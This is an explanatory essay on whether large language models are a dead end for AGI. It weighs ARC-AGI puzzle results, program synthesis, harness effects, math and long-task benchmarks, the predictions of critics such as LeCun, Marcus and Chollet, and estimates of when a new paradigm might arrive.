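Each puzzle shows pairs of coloured grids, with an input and the output that some rule produces from it. The solver has to work out the rule, which is different in every puzzle, and apply it to a new input. According to Cognizant's *Small AI Model Reaches 76% on ARC-AGI 1* (2026), the grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells, the cells come in ten colours, and a puzzle usually has two to six examples.

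Here is an invented miniature with three-by-three grids. The digits stand for colours and 0 for an empty cell.

| Grid | Top row | Middle row | Bottom row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1, input | 2 0 5 | 0 0 0 | 0 3 0 |
| Example 1, output | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 2 3 5 |
| Example 2, input | 4 0 0 | 0 0 6 | 1 0 0 |
| Example 2, output | 0 0 0 | 4 0 0 | 1 0 6 |
| Test, input | 7 8 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 |

The rule "move every coloured cell to the bottom row" fits the first example but not the second, where the 4 stops on top of the 1. The cells fall as if they had weight, so the test answer has an empty top row, then 0 8 0, then 7 2 0.

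A solver could also get this answer without having learned the rule properly. *PotARCin* (2026) tests whether a system that produces the right output on ARC-AGI-1, the original set of puzzles, can also reuse the rule in closely related tasks. Marcus's copying network would have failed such a test.

Prior experience is also hard to control. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think in 2025, the model used the correct ARC numbers for the colours without being told that the puzzles came from ARC. ARC Prize took this as strong evidence that the model had been trained on a lot of ARC data. If so, it had much more experience than the handful of examples in each puzzle, and it was less efficient in Chollet's sense than its score suggests.

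### Searching for a program

Program synthesis, Chollet's preferred method, would solve such a puzzle by finding a short program that turns every example input into its output. It builds programs from a library of simple operations. If the library includes operations for rotating a grid and sliding coloured cells to the right, a three-step program can solve the miniature puzzle by rotating the grid a quarter turn anticlockwise, sliding the coloured cells right, and rotating the grid back.

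Searching for the right program is hard because the number of possible programs grows so quickly with their length. A library of 20 operations gives 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 programs of three steps, 3.2 million of five steps, and about 10 trillion of ten. A computer that tests a million programs a second would need about 3 seconds to test all the five-step programs and nearly four months to test all the ten-step ones.

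A neural network can cut this down by predicting from the examples which operations are worth trying. If it narrows each choice from 20 operations to 4, there are only 4^5 = 1,024 programs of five steps, and about a million of ten steps, which the same computer can test in a second. Deep learning works somewhat like a chess player's intuition about which moves to consider, and the search checks exactly whether each program fits the examples.

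The network will sometimes leave out an operation that the program needs. If its four choices at each step include the right one 95% of the time, the search will include a five-step solution 77% of the time and a ten-step solution 60% of the time. LeCun used the same arithmetic against LLMs, but here the computer can easily detect a failure by running each candidate on the examples and checking whether the outputs match. If none of the 1,024 five-step candidates works, it can allow six operations per step and try 7,776.

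Two other problems are harder to solve. Several programs may reproduce all the examples but give different outputs on the test, in which case the usual choice is the shortest program. And no search can find a program that needs an operation the library can't express. One 2025 entry, by E. Pang, adds to its library as it solves puzzles. Researchers have also tried putting neural networks inside the program itself. *Neurosymbolic Program Synthesis* (Chaudhuri, 2025) surveys this and other ways to combine search and learning.

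Chollet and his ARC Prize co-founder, Mike Knoop, launched the company Ndea to pursue program synthesis guided by deep learning. ARC Prize listed no 2025 prizewinning entries under Ndea's name, so evidence on whether this approach works has to come from other people's systems.

### How the alternatives have done on ARC

Under Chollet's definition of intelligence, efficiency matters as much as accuracy. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026), a survey, found that systems with similar accuracy differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency.

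The table below covers two generations of puzzles. ARC-AGI-2 is harder for machines, but a human study in *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) established that people can solve all of its tasks with no prior training. The scores for the 2025 entries come from ARC Prize. The size of the winning model, NVARC, comes from NVIDIA, where two researchers built it. Cognizant, Case and Danger, and Vakde (in *44% on ARC-AGI-1 in 67 cents*) reported three later results for their own systems. The last row comes from the winner's press release, *Österreichische KI-Forschungsinitiative gewinnt internationalen KI ARC Prize* (2026).

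| System | How it works | Weights | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CompressARC (2025) | A network that trains on one puzzle at a time | 76,000 | 20% | 4% | 20 minutes a puzzle on one consumer graphics card |
| Tiny Recursive Model (2025) | A network that keeps revising its answer | 7 million | 45% | 8% | – |
| SOAR (2025) | An LLM that writes programs and learns from its own searches | – | 52% | – | – |
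| NVARC (2025 winner) | A fine-tuned language model with small recursive networks | 4 billion | – | 24% | $0.20 a puzzle |
| Vakde's model | A small transformer trained only on ARC puzzles | – | 44% | 7% | $0.67 in total |
| AlexNot (2026) | Program search with no neural network | None | – | 13% | $0.000035 a puzzle |
| Cognizant's model (2026) | A small transformer trained only on ARC puzzles | 75 million | 76% | 17% | 4 hours on one data-centre chip |
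| Fields Model (2026 winner) | Open-source AI running offline | – | – | 91% | – |

The rows are only roughly comparable, because Vakde, Cognizant, and Case and Danger used public puzzles, which anyone can study while designing a system, while the two winners were tested on hidden ones.

CompressARC, the oddest entry, does no training in advance. For each puzzle, it starts with random weights, uses gradient descent to find the most compact description of the examples, and derives the answer from that description. The Tiny Recursive Model starts with a guess at the answer and some numerical working notes. It updates the notes several times, uses them to improve the answer, and repeats this up to 16 times. Neither model needs anything like the text used to train an LLM, which supports Chollet's view that size and knowledge are not the same as reasoning.

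But the small networks did much worse on the second set of puzzles. The Tiny Recursive Model fell from 45% to 8%, Vakde's from 44% to 7%, and Cognizant's from 76% to 17%. Much of what they had learned evidently applied only to the first set, ARC-AGI-1, so their efficiency there isn't quite what Chollet means by efficiency.

The evidence for program search is mixed too. AlexNot shows that search without any neural network can solve some of the puzzles at almost no cost. When Case and Danger combined it with NVARC, the combination scored 31.53% on the contest leaderboard, compared with NVARC's 24.03% in 2025, though the two figures may come from different hidden puzzles. A higher combined score would be expected if program search and neural networks succeed on different problems.

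Cognizant's experience suggests the opposite. The company set out to train a network to guide an evolutionary search, which tries variations on its best attempts so far. The search was disappointing, but the model in the table, which the company had built only to generate candidate answers, proved interesting.

Supporters of program synthesis can claim some of the successes of neural networks by stretching the term. ARC Prize describes the Tiny Recursive Model and CompressARC as learning a program for each task in the weights of a network, and calls an LLM's chain of thought a program in natural language. This description has some merit, but if a chain of thought counts as a program, then LLMs have been doing program synthesis since 2024, and the alternative Chollet proposes differs little from what they already do.

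The 2026 results make the line even harder to draw. Faisal (2026) reports in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed the 85% mark on ARC-AGI-2 that unlocked the grand prize, a year after the best entry had scored 24%. Yi-Chia Chen won with 91.25%. By then, the best general-purpose LLM, which was not subject to the contest's computing limits, had reached 95.8%, according to ARC Prize's *Results* page. A model with 76 million weights, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard, well above small networks the year before but well below the winners.

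The parallel contest on ARC-AGI-3 shows most clearly how the leading entries work. It puts a system in unfamiliar video games without telling it the rules or the goal. ARC Prize (2026) described the top three entries in a round that closed on 30 June, and all of them ran open LLMs with 27 to 31 billion weights. The leading entry, from Tufa Labs, had its LLM write short Python programs, run them, check the result and try again. Tufa Labs won the final in December with 72.56%.

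This is in effect Chollet's guided search, with Python as the library and an LLM as the guide. The team also found that handmade tools made the model play worse, which Sutton would have predicted and Marcus might not have. So the program-writing system Chollet wants may well have an LLM at its centre, and someone preparing for it should not assume it will differ greatly from today's models.

### Where the three critics disagree

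Marcus and LeCun both say that AI needs a model of the world, but they disagree about symbols. In *Deep Learning Alone Isn’t Getting Us To Human-Like AI*, Marcus calls the debate over symbols perhaps the most fundamental in AI for nearly 70 years. LeCun gave his side in Noema's *What AI Can Tell Us About Intelligence*, which he wrote with the philosopher Jacob Browning. They point out that critics used to complain that deep learning needed too many hand-labelled examples, until self-supervised learning removed the need. Critics now say that networks can't manipulate symbols, but many researchers in the field think that networks are already learning to, as people do when they learn long multiplication at school.

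LeCun also has a technical reason to keep symbols out of the foundations. His system learns and plans by making small adjustments that lower a cost function, and a rule or a line of code can't be adjusted gradually. For example, there is no intermediate step to try between "add" and "subtract". Chollet accepts these jumps, so his system has to search among the alternatives.

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet also disagree about video. LeCun thinks a machine must learn mostly by watching the world. Marcus doubted in 2020 that giving a system like GPT-2 more kinds of input would fix its lack of explicit models. Chollet's puzzles require hardly any perception.

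Marcus and Chollet are closer to each other than to LeCun, but Marcus wants to give a machine a great deal of knowledge, while Chollet counts built-in knowledge against it. On the copying task, LeCun would probably redesign the network, as he did in the 1980s with convolutional networks, which apply the same weights at every position in an image. Marcus would add an operation that copies whatever a variable holds. Chollet would search for the shortest program that reproduces the four examples, which would favor "return the input" over the longer "return the input with its last digit set to 0".

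## Checking the dead-end claim against results up to late 2026

LeCun, Marcus and Chollet have each predicted things that LLMs would fail to do. Some of those predictions have turned out wrong, some still hold, and some are too vague for any result to contradict.

1. Write down what the critic said, when, and about which kind of system.
2. Find the best later result. It counts for more if an outsider ran the test and the developer had never seen the problems.
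3. Mark the statement failed, standing or too vague to score.
4. If it failed, ask whether the system that succeeded was still an LLM in the sense the critic meant.

A month after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Afifi-Sabet republished Chollet's old remark about the company, so a reader could easily mistake it for Chollet's verdict on that model.

The dead-end claim may still be true even if a statement made in support of it turns out to be false. If someone says LLMs will never become AGI because they can't do arithmetic, and LLMs then learn arithmetic, he has lost one reason but may have others.

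### Puzzles the models had not seen

For years, Chollet's first set of puzzles, ARC-AGI-1, was good evidence that LLMs could not adapt to anything new. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's reasoning model o3, which had been trained on the public puzzles, scored 75.7%, or 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. Willison (2024) recorded Chollet's reaction: "All intuition about AI capabilities will need to get updated for o3."

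In the spring of 2025, o3 scored no more than 3% on the harder set, ARC-AGI-2. GPT-5.6 reached 92.5% on 9 July 2026, according to ARC Prize, and by November Anthropic and Google also had models above 90%.

Software built around the model is unlikely to explain these scores. Under ARC Prize's testing policy, the model receives a puzzle and returns a grid, with no agent harness and no tools for running code. But the policy has weaknesses. ARC Prize runs each model only once. It also sends the puzzles to the companies' servers, and it admits that the companies' agreements not to keep them may not prevent all leaks. Companies can also train on large numbers of similar puzzles. The results show that LLMs can solve new puzzles of a familiar kind, but not that they learned to do so as efficiently as Chollet's definition of intelligence requires.

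### One model, two scores

ARC-AGI-3, the set of unfamiliar video games that ARC Prize released in March 2026, tests adaptation better because its format was also new. The best model at launch scored 0.5%. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the organization ran Astra in two harnesses in September, where it scored 62.7% in one and 99.9% in the other.

- **The Standard harness** is the same minimal program for every company's model. The model can write notes and carry them forward, but it loses the rest of its reasoning between requests.
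- **The Provider Adapter harness** uses memory features that the developer built for its own model. It preserves the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next. When the conversation gets long, it condenses the older part so that the model can keep using it.

The first score is for comparing models under equal conditions, while the second is closer to what a customer could get from the product. Nothing in ARC Prize's description of the adapter concerns the games, so the adapter adds memory without giving the model hints.

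The memory made more difference than extra reasoning did. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to none, 34 points more than in the Standard harness at maximum effort. Where both setups solved a game at the same effort level, the adapter runs used about half as many tokens, presumably because Astra kept redoing earlier reasoning in the Standard harness.

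| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best model at launch | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 79.3% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | November | 63.9% | 99.1% |

The Opus 5 score comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). The November scores come from Infobae, which reports the best Standard score of any model by then as 81.2%.

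Reading down a column shows how much the models improved, and reading across a row shows how much the memory helped. Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which mixes the two effects. In the Standard harness, the score still rose eightfold in two months, from 7.8% to 62.7%.

The score also depends on how efficiently the model plays, not just on how many games it finishes. eWeek's *Every AI Model Fails This New Intelligence Test* explains that ARC Prize squares the model's efficiency, so a model that needs 100 actions where a person needs 10 gets 1%. A model that finished every level but used 26% more actions than people would score about 63%, about the same as a model that matched people on 63% of the levels and failed the rest. One critic complained that ARC Prize had designed the scoring to produce low numbers.

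OpenAI made a different complaint in July in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), which described what happened when Sol kept its reasoning and condensed its older context. Sol finished all six levels of a game in which no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first. According to The Decoder, ARC Prize replied that it used a standardized setup to keep the comparison fair. In September, ARC Prize began publishing both kinds of score.

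When ARC-AGI-3 came out, Chollet argued that if a model needs an elaborate harness of prompts and programs built by people to perform well, then the people have done the thinking. This is a good objection to a harness full of advice about particular games, but a much weaker one to a general memory, which helps with any long task. The adapter score is therefore better evidence on the dead-end claim, since companies aren't selling systems that forget their reasoning after every move. A stricter judge could fairly side with ARC Prize, which thinks a future AGI should succeed even in the Standard harness.

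Strands Agents reported 99.95% for Opus 5 in its own harness, compared with the official 30.16%. This result deserves less weight because the company was advertising its software and presumably used the public games.

ARC Prize wrongly predicted that people would keep needing fewer actions than AI. It tested about 500 members of the public, and Astra with the adapter used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of the levels. ARC Prize called the model a step change but declined to call it AGI, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of life. Chollet reviewed that post before publication. He doesn't seem to have expected the test to last. The forum user intenex quoted his February forecast that models would saturate ARC-AGI-3 in about a year, and with the adapter it took about seven months.

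Chollet's criterion for AGI is that people can no longer invent tests that AI systems fail, so replacing each beaten test with a new one fits his criterion, though it may look like moving the goalposts. By that criterion, the relevant measure is how long each test lasts. ARC-AGI-1 lasted five years, ARC-AGI-2 about sixteen months, and ARC-AGI-3 six months if one accepts the adapter score.

### Mathematics and long tasks

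In 2023 LeCun listed mathematics among the things LLMs were not good for. OpenAI says Astra scored 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, the hardest part of a set of advanced problems maintained by the research institute Epoch AI. The best score when Tier 4 launched in July 2025 was about 5%, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). The two scores aren't strictly comparable, because Epoch corrected the problems in between. A computer can also check the answers, and developers can most easily train models on tasks of that kind. Even so, LeCun's statement about mathematics has proved wrong.

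His argument about compounding errors needs a different test. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures the length of tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. Length here means how long a skilled person would need. This time horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 and 214 minutes for GPT-5, according to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), though METR later found that its method had somewhat inflated recent values. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, it was at least 16 hours. METR considers its tasks unreliable for measuring longer horizons, so differences beyond that point are weak evidence.

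LeCun's formula can be rewritten for these horizons. If a model fails at a constant rate and has a horizon of H hours, its chance of completing a task of t hours is

P(success) = 0.5^(t/H)

A model with a horizon of 16 hours would complete a 32-hour task 25% of the time and a task of about 14 minutes 99% of the time. So errors may still compound much as LeCun described, and a long horizon doesn't make a model reliable. But he also said that nobody could fix the problem without a major redesign. The horizon grew from 3.5 minutes to 16 hours, a factor of about 270, with models that still write one token after another.

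### Predicting the results of actions

LeCun's main complaint, that AI agents cannot predict what their actions will do, no longer fully holds. When ARC Prize let Astra write and run code in a third harness, called PRO-LONG, Astra wrote a separate set of tools for each game. For a maze with guards, it wrote one program to find a path and another for combat. It also wrote a third to predict how patrols would move and a fourth to compare its predictions with what happened, which amounts to a world model in LeCun's terms.

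Transformer describes a 2022 experiment in which researchers trained a small GPT on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Although the network had never seen the board or the rules, its internal activity represented the positions of the pieces. An Othello board is a very small world, however, and it is less clear whether networks form good models of larger ones without being told to. In a later experiment, researchers trained networks to give nearly perfect driving directions in New York, but the map inside those networks was full of impossible routes. Good predictions evidently do not guarantee a good world model. The flaws in the model matter most when a road is closed and the usual directions no longer work.

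### What LLMs still can't do

LeCun now prefers examples from the physical world. In the 22 November post that NDTV reported, he made his point about driving and added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without prior training. One reader replied that a 17-year-old who learns to drive has already had 17 years of training.

That reply explains only part of the difference. The Transformer article's author needed 50 hours of practice to get a licence, while Waymo's driverless cars have covered more than 200 million miles. At 25 miles an hour, that is 8 million hours, or 160,000 times as much practice. If every waking hour since the teenager's birth counts as practice, about 100,000 hours, the ratio falls to 80. Both ratios overstate how much practice Waymo needed, because its cars kept driving after they had learned to drive well, but they also leave out billions of simulated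 miles.

Other readers pointed out that driverless cars already carry paying passengers. LeCun's statement still holds because he meant cars that can drive anywhere. But Waymo's software is not an LLM, so its slow learning is a problem for deep learning in general, and LeCun's own design has not yet solved it.

Learning on the job is a more direct problem for LLMs. A model with fixed weights has to store what it learns on the job in notes or other external memory. Astra's notes were good enough for it to learn a game in one sitting. But an accountant improves over years, partly in ways she could never write down, and none of the ARC tests measures that kind of improvement.

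AI research is another area where the best models have fallen short. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished research papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. The study covered only two papers and came out in July, before Astra. Still, deciding which results are worth having may be harder to train than getting code to run, because no program can check the answer.

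### Are the successful systems still LLMs?

Marcus answers much of this evidence by arguing that the successful systems are no longer LLMs. In *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM*, written after Anthropic accidentally released the Claude Code software, he pointed to a 3,167-line component that consists largely of if-then rules, with 486 branch points. He called it classical symbolic AI and claimed "massive vindication".

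He can fairly claim to have predicted this. In 2018 he wrote that the field should keep deep learning as one tool among many, and in 2020 and 2022 he proposed hybrids, all well before today's agents. Infobae gives the example of OpenAI trying in 2024 to make a model produce output in an exact format. Training alone achieved this 93% of the time, and adding a rule-based program that blocked every other format raised the rate to 100%. For the same reason, a company that never wants to refund more than $500 should put the limit in the payment software, where the model can't override it.

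But "neurosymbolic" is an empty description if it covers any network with conventional software around it. By that standard, the first ChatGPT probably qualified, since an ordinary program passed the user's messages to the model. The estimate that infrastructure makes up 98.4% of Claude Code is based on lines of code, so most of the agent's ability could still come from the model.

We can better tell where the ability comes from by changing one part and holding the other constant. In the Standard harness, better models raised the ARC-AGI-3 score from 0.5% to 81.2% in eight months. With Astra held constant, better memory raised it from 62.7% to 99.9%. On ARC-AGI-2, models went from 3% to over 90% without an agent harness. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, told an interviewer in July that his team deletes instructions and unneeded code with each new model. Apart from the visual interface,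 nearly everything left concerns security, permissions and automatic checks. If most of the reasoning came from the rules, better models should not make so many of them unnecessary.

So Marcus was right about how companies would make AI dependable enough to use, but that does not show that general ability must come from symbolic software. Astra's game notes used a compact algebraic shorthand to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next, which is close to the explicit record that Marcus says a system needs. But Astra invented the shorthand on its own, as LeCun and Browning expected networks to learn to do.

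Marcus doesn't think the problem is solved either. *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* describes the approach as only a starting point, and in July he denied seeing the labs' use of harnesses as a failure. By November, according to Infobae, he was calling the additions "patches" and arguing that the field had to start from scratch. One can hold both views, but then the success of Claude Code is weak evidence that the field is moving in the direction he recommends.

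In December 2024 Marcus also published a bet with Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, on how many of ten tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2027. The tasks include mastering a new video game within hours and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel Prize. Marcus wins if AI can do fewer than eight. The bet covers AI of any design, so losing it would not prove him wrong about LLMs.

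### The score so far

| Critic | Statement | Best later evidence | Mark | Still an LLM? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeCun, 2023 | LLMs are not good for mathematics | 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4 | Failed | Yes, with further training |
| LeCun, 2023 | Only a major redesign can stop errors compounding | METR horizons of 16 hours or more | Failed | Yes, unless long reasoning counts as a redesign |
| LeCun, 2026 | Hardly any agents can predict the effects of their actions | Astra's models of games | Failed for simple games, standing for the physical world | Yes, with tools for running code |
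| LeCun, 2026 | No robot matches an eight-year-old, and no car can drive everywhere | Driverless taxis in some places | Standing | No |
| Marcus, 2020 | Systems like GPT-2 don't keep track of particular facts | Astra's notes on objects and positions | Failed for later LLMs | Yes, with notes |
| Marcus, 2022 | AI needs symbols as well as deep learning | Claude Code for, ARC-AGI-2 against | Too vague | Disputed |
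| ARC Prize, 2026 | AI will need more actions than people | Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels | Failed | Yes, with added memory |
| LeCun, 2025 | "Just" scaling LLMs won't produce human-level AI | Companies now do much more than scale | Too vague | Disputed |

The statements that failed are mostly about a particular skill. The dead-end claim itself is hard to score without deciding how many additions turn an LLM into something else. For choosing safety research, the best test is whether the additions would stop current safety methods from working. Saved notes and a spending limit probably would not, but weights that change every day might. Anyone who marks every statement as failed, or every one as still standing, has probably adjusted the wording after seeing the results.

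A funder can use the table to update her probability for the dead-end claim. Suppose, with invented numbers again, that she starts at 80%, or odds of 4 to 1. She judges that the results in puzzles and mathematics were three times as likely if LLMs lead to AGI as if they don't, which lowers the odds to 4 to 3. She also judges that the lack of progress with robots and learning on the job was 1.5 times as likely if LLMs don't lead to AGI, which raises the odds to 2 to 1, or 67%. With her other estimates unchanged, the chance that all four claims in the popular argument are true falls from 18% to 15%.

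She would make a serious mistake if she counted ARC-AGI-2, ARC-AGI-3 and FrontierMath as three independent pieces of evidence, because the same few models produced all three results. If she tripled the odds against the claim for each result, her confidence in the claim would fall from 80% to 13%.

Expert opinion is a reasonable starting point, but it isn't enough to settle the claim. Infobae cites a survey of 475 AI specialists in which 76% thought it unlikely that scaling current approaches would produce general intelligence. That was in March 2025, before nearly all the results in the table.

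### Observations that should change the answer

A fair judge should give the dead-end claim more weight if:

- scores in the Standard harness stall below 100% through several new generations of models;
- ARC Prize's next test, which may involve open-ended invention, stays easy for people and nearly impossible for LLMs for two years or more;
- models do much worse on freshly written puzzles than on sets that have been in use for a year;
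- developers have to add more task-specific rules to their harnesses with each new model;
- researchers keep rejecting AI-written work when they repeat the study by Kirgis and colleagues with newer models and many more papers;
- a robot built without an LLM learns housework from a few hours of practice, and LLM-based robots can't.

The claim should lose weight if:

- an LLM starts a job knowing little about it and is clearly better after six months, without its developer retraining it;
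- an LLM-based robot learns to do housework in a strange home in about as many hours as a person needs;
- the original authors, not knowing who wrote what, accept AI-written answers to their research questions about as often as human ones;
- models reach 100% in the Standard harness and then do nearly as well on a new kind of test in its first month;
- harnesses keep shrinking while the tasks that agents complete get longer.

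## Does a new paradigm mean a long wait?

Yann LeCun firmly rejects LLMs, yet he expects their replacement soon. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2025, he said another AI revolution was very likely within three to five years, according to AIwire's *Meta’s Chief AI Scientist Yann LeCun Questions the Longevity of Current GenAI* (2025). That would put it between early 2028 and early 2030. He thought nobody in their right mind would make an LLM the central component of an AI system after that.

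LeCun predicted a new paradigm, which may arrive well before human-level AI does. If his team's plan worked, he said, the new systems "may have some level of common sense" and might learn how the world works by observing it. A machine could do that and still be far from AGI. But LeCun expects a revolution by 2030, so his views don't support the claim that nothing much will happen before 2040. In a September 2026 lecture at Sciences Po in Paris, covered in Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026), he again said that LLMs were not a viable path to humanlike intelligence.

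### What others have said about dates

François Chollet complained on a 2024 podcast that OpenAI had set back AGI by five to ten years, a claim that doesn't include a date for AGI's arrival. As Afifi-Sabet explains it, the delay happened because money went to LLMs at the expense of other designs. If Chollet is right about the cause, the delay should shrink as investors fund the alternatives, which they have begun to do with AMI Labs and Ineffable Intelligence.

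Gary Marcus mostly predicts when AGI will not arrive. Axios' *Gary Marcus says LLMs are a "dress rehearsal" for AGI* (2025) reported his description of LLMs that December. The following August, Elon Musk predicted that AI would do anything digital at a superhuman level by the end of 2027. Marcus (2026) doubted this in *Elon Musk is on a prediction rampage* and recalled that in April 2024 Musk had expected AI smarter than any one person around the end of 2025. Both dates were less than two years away when Musk gave them. Marcus says he offered to bet a million dollars each time and got no answer. He also estimated that AI had so far done roughly none of the ten tasks in his bet with Miles Brundage. Marcus could win all of these bets even if AGI arrived in 2031.

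*François Chollet on why LLMs won't scale to AGI* quotes the 2025 survey in which 76% of AI specialists doubted that scaling current approaches would yield AGI. This result has a similar limitation, because we can't infer from their views on one route how long they expected another to take.

Demis Hassabis has moved his estimate for AGI closer. In December 2025 he said it could be five to ten years away. In October 2026 he said two to three years, which means 2028 or 2029, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. He defines AGI as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years* (2026). His estimate deserves somewhat less weight because he runs a company that sells AI and has admitted that he chose some of his urgent language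 to get governments' attention.

Hassabis doesn't think that LLMs have everything they need. In an interview in April 2026 he listed continuous learning, memory and reliable reasoning as unsolved problems, and he has put the chance that one or two big ideas are missing at about 50%. Suppose his latest forecast amounts to a 75% chance of AGI by the end of 2029. At most about 50 of those 75 percentage points can come from futures in which no big idea is missing. In the remaining futures, which make up at least 25 points, researchers find the missing ideas and build AGI by then. So if big ideas are missing, he would be giving at least roughly even odds that AGI arrives by the end of 2029 anyway.

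### Four positions

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher, studies what he calls brain-like AGI. This future AI would learn from its own experience using a world model and a built-in reward function, as he thinks the brain does. In *Foom & Doom 1*, Byrnes (2025) complains that many people recognize only two possibilities, that LLMs will become AGI within a couple of years or that the whole idea is hype. There are at least four, because AGI could come from LLMs or from another design, and either could arrive soon or much later.

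| | AGI by the end of 2032 | AGI after 2032 |
|---|---|---|
| **LLMs get there** | Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic | Economists who see AI as a normal technology |
| **AGI needs a new paradigm** | Hassabis, if one or two big ideas are missing | Byrnes, for most of his range of dates |

Amodei said in January 2025 that AI would outperform nearly everyone at nearly everything in two or three years, according to Free Press Journal. The economists are harder to place because Byrnes doesn't attribute a date to them. He says they expect people to do a great deal of development work to fit AI into each industry, which suggests slow progress without any new paradigm. LeCun, Marcus and Chollet belong in the bottom row, but their remarks about timing don't show which column they belong in.

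Byrnes expects superintelligence in "probably 5 to 25 years", or between 2030 and 2050. He points out to people who find this too early that LLMs went from not existing in 2018 to GPT-4 in 2023. He tells people who find it too late that 2050 is not far enough away to rule out, and that he doubts, from his impression of current research, that anyone will get there in under five years. Spreading his probability evenly over 2030 to 2050 would put about one-eighth of it before the end of 2032.

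Some people go further and call AGI by 2032 extremely unlikely. They argue that nobody knows what the next paradigm is, and that a long period of development would follow its discovery. The history of LLMs gives some support to both them and Byrnes. Progress from 2018 to 2023 was astonishing, but by late 2026 LLMs still did not meet the more demanding definitions of AGI.

### Alexander's estimate

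In Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander estimates the wait using Lindy's law, a rule of thumb that something with no known lifespan will probably last about as long again as it has lasted so far. The transformer is nine years old, so he guesses that the next advance of that size is nine years away. Modern deep learning is sixteen years old, so he guesses that the next advance as big as that is sixteen years away.

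The rule follows from the assumption that today is a random moment in the gap between two advances. Let t be the number of years since the last one. The wait will exceed a further s years only if the whole gap is longer than t + s, which means that less than t/(t + s) of it has passed. For a random moment, the probability of this is the same fraction:

P(waiting more than s years) = t / (t + s)

The probability of waiting longer than s is one half when s equals t, so the median wait is t. It is three quarters when s is t/3, so there is a 25% chance that the advance comes within that time. For a transformer-sized advance, t/3 is three years, and for one the size of deep learning it is a little over five. Alexander observes that people who expect LLMs to reach AGI think it will take about this long.

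The formula also gives a 25% chance of waiting more than 3t, which is 27 years for an advance like the transformer and 48 years for one like deep learning. This offers some support to people who already expect a long wait, but not enough for them to be sure of it.

The table applies the formula to four of the advances on Alexander's list, counting from 2026.

| An advance as big as | Years since | Chance by 2029 | Chance by 2032 | Chance by 2051 |
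|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning models (2024) | 2 | 60% | 75% | 93% |
| The transformer (2017) | 9 | 25% | 40% | 74% |
| Modern deep learning (2010) | 16 | 16% | 27% | 61% |
| The multi-layer perceptron (1967) | 59 | 5% | 9% | 30% |

### Testing the estimate

The expected wait depends greatly on which row is used, and the formula doesn't determine that choice. A more radical missing idea is likely to take longer to arrive. LeCun would keep deep learning and replace what came after it, so the transformer row fits his view fairly well. A skeptic who thinks the whole field has been on the wrong track since the 1960s should use the last row, which gives them good reason to expect a long wait.

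Hassabis says that "one or two" ideas may be missing, and needing two rather than one could make a long wait much more likely. Suppose transformer-sized advances come at random, on average once every nine years. The chance of at least one in the six years to 2032 is then 49%, but the chance of at least two is 14%.

The new paradigm may also have been discovered already. LeCun published his design in 2022, so if it turns out to be the right one, the discovery is four years old and only the development remains. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026) found it "extraordinarily vindicating" that OpenAI's model builds symbolic world models, which he had recommended for nearly a decade. He doesn't regard this as proof of AGI, and he says the key question is how robust the ability is. If it is robust, an LLM product already has one of the ingredients he considered missing.

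Alexander expects the next AI paradigm to come sooner than Lindy's law predicts, because AI has gained researchers unusually quickly. Using up the easy ideas should make the next one take longer to find, but he argues that fields also gain researchers over time, and that the two effects usually cancel out.

That reply depends on what the new researchers are working on. If a field grows tenfold while the share of its people studying alternatives falls from 50% to 5%, the number studying alternatives hasn't changed. Chollet made this complaint about LLMs. Some ideas also take a long time for reasons that have little to do with difficulty. Byrnes mentions wheels on suitcases, which people could have invented many years earlier. A simple idea can go undiscovered for decades until someone suddenly finds it, so the number of people looking is only a rough guide to how long a discovery will take.

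Alexander also argues that a new paradigm wouldn't be necessary until LLMs stop improving. He thinks companies would then spend a few confused months trying the proposals they already have, find one that works and carry on at the old pace. This is too optimistic for two reasons. The right proposal may not be among those they have. LLMs may also keep getting better at mathematics and programming, and keep earning money, without getting any closer to learning on the job. Companies would then have little reason to look for a new paradigm. This situation would fit LeCun's description of a dead end, and it could last a long time.

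A new paradigm might take years to develop even if researchers found it soon. The transformer appeared five years before ChatGPT. Alexander attributes most of that time to scaling up, which the industry has now done, so a company could quickly give a new design as much computing power as it needed. Byrnes agrees that a lack of data centres or trained engineers won't delay the next paradigm, and he thinks it would need far less computing power than LLMs do. But much of today's software and expertise is specific to LLMs, and a design that learns by acting in the physical world might need robots that don't exist yet.

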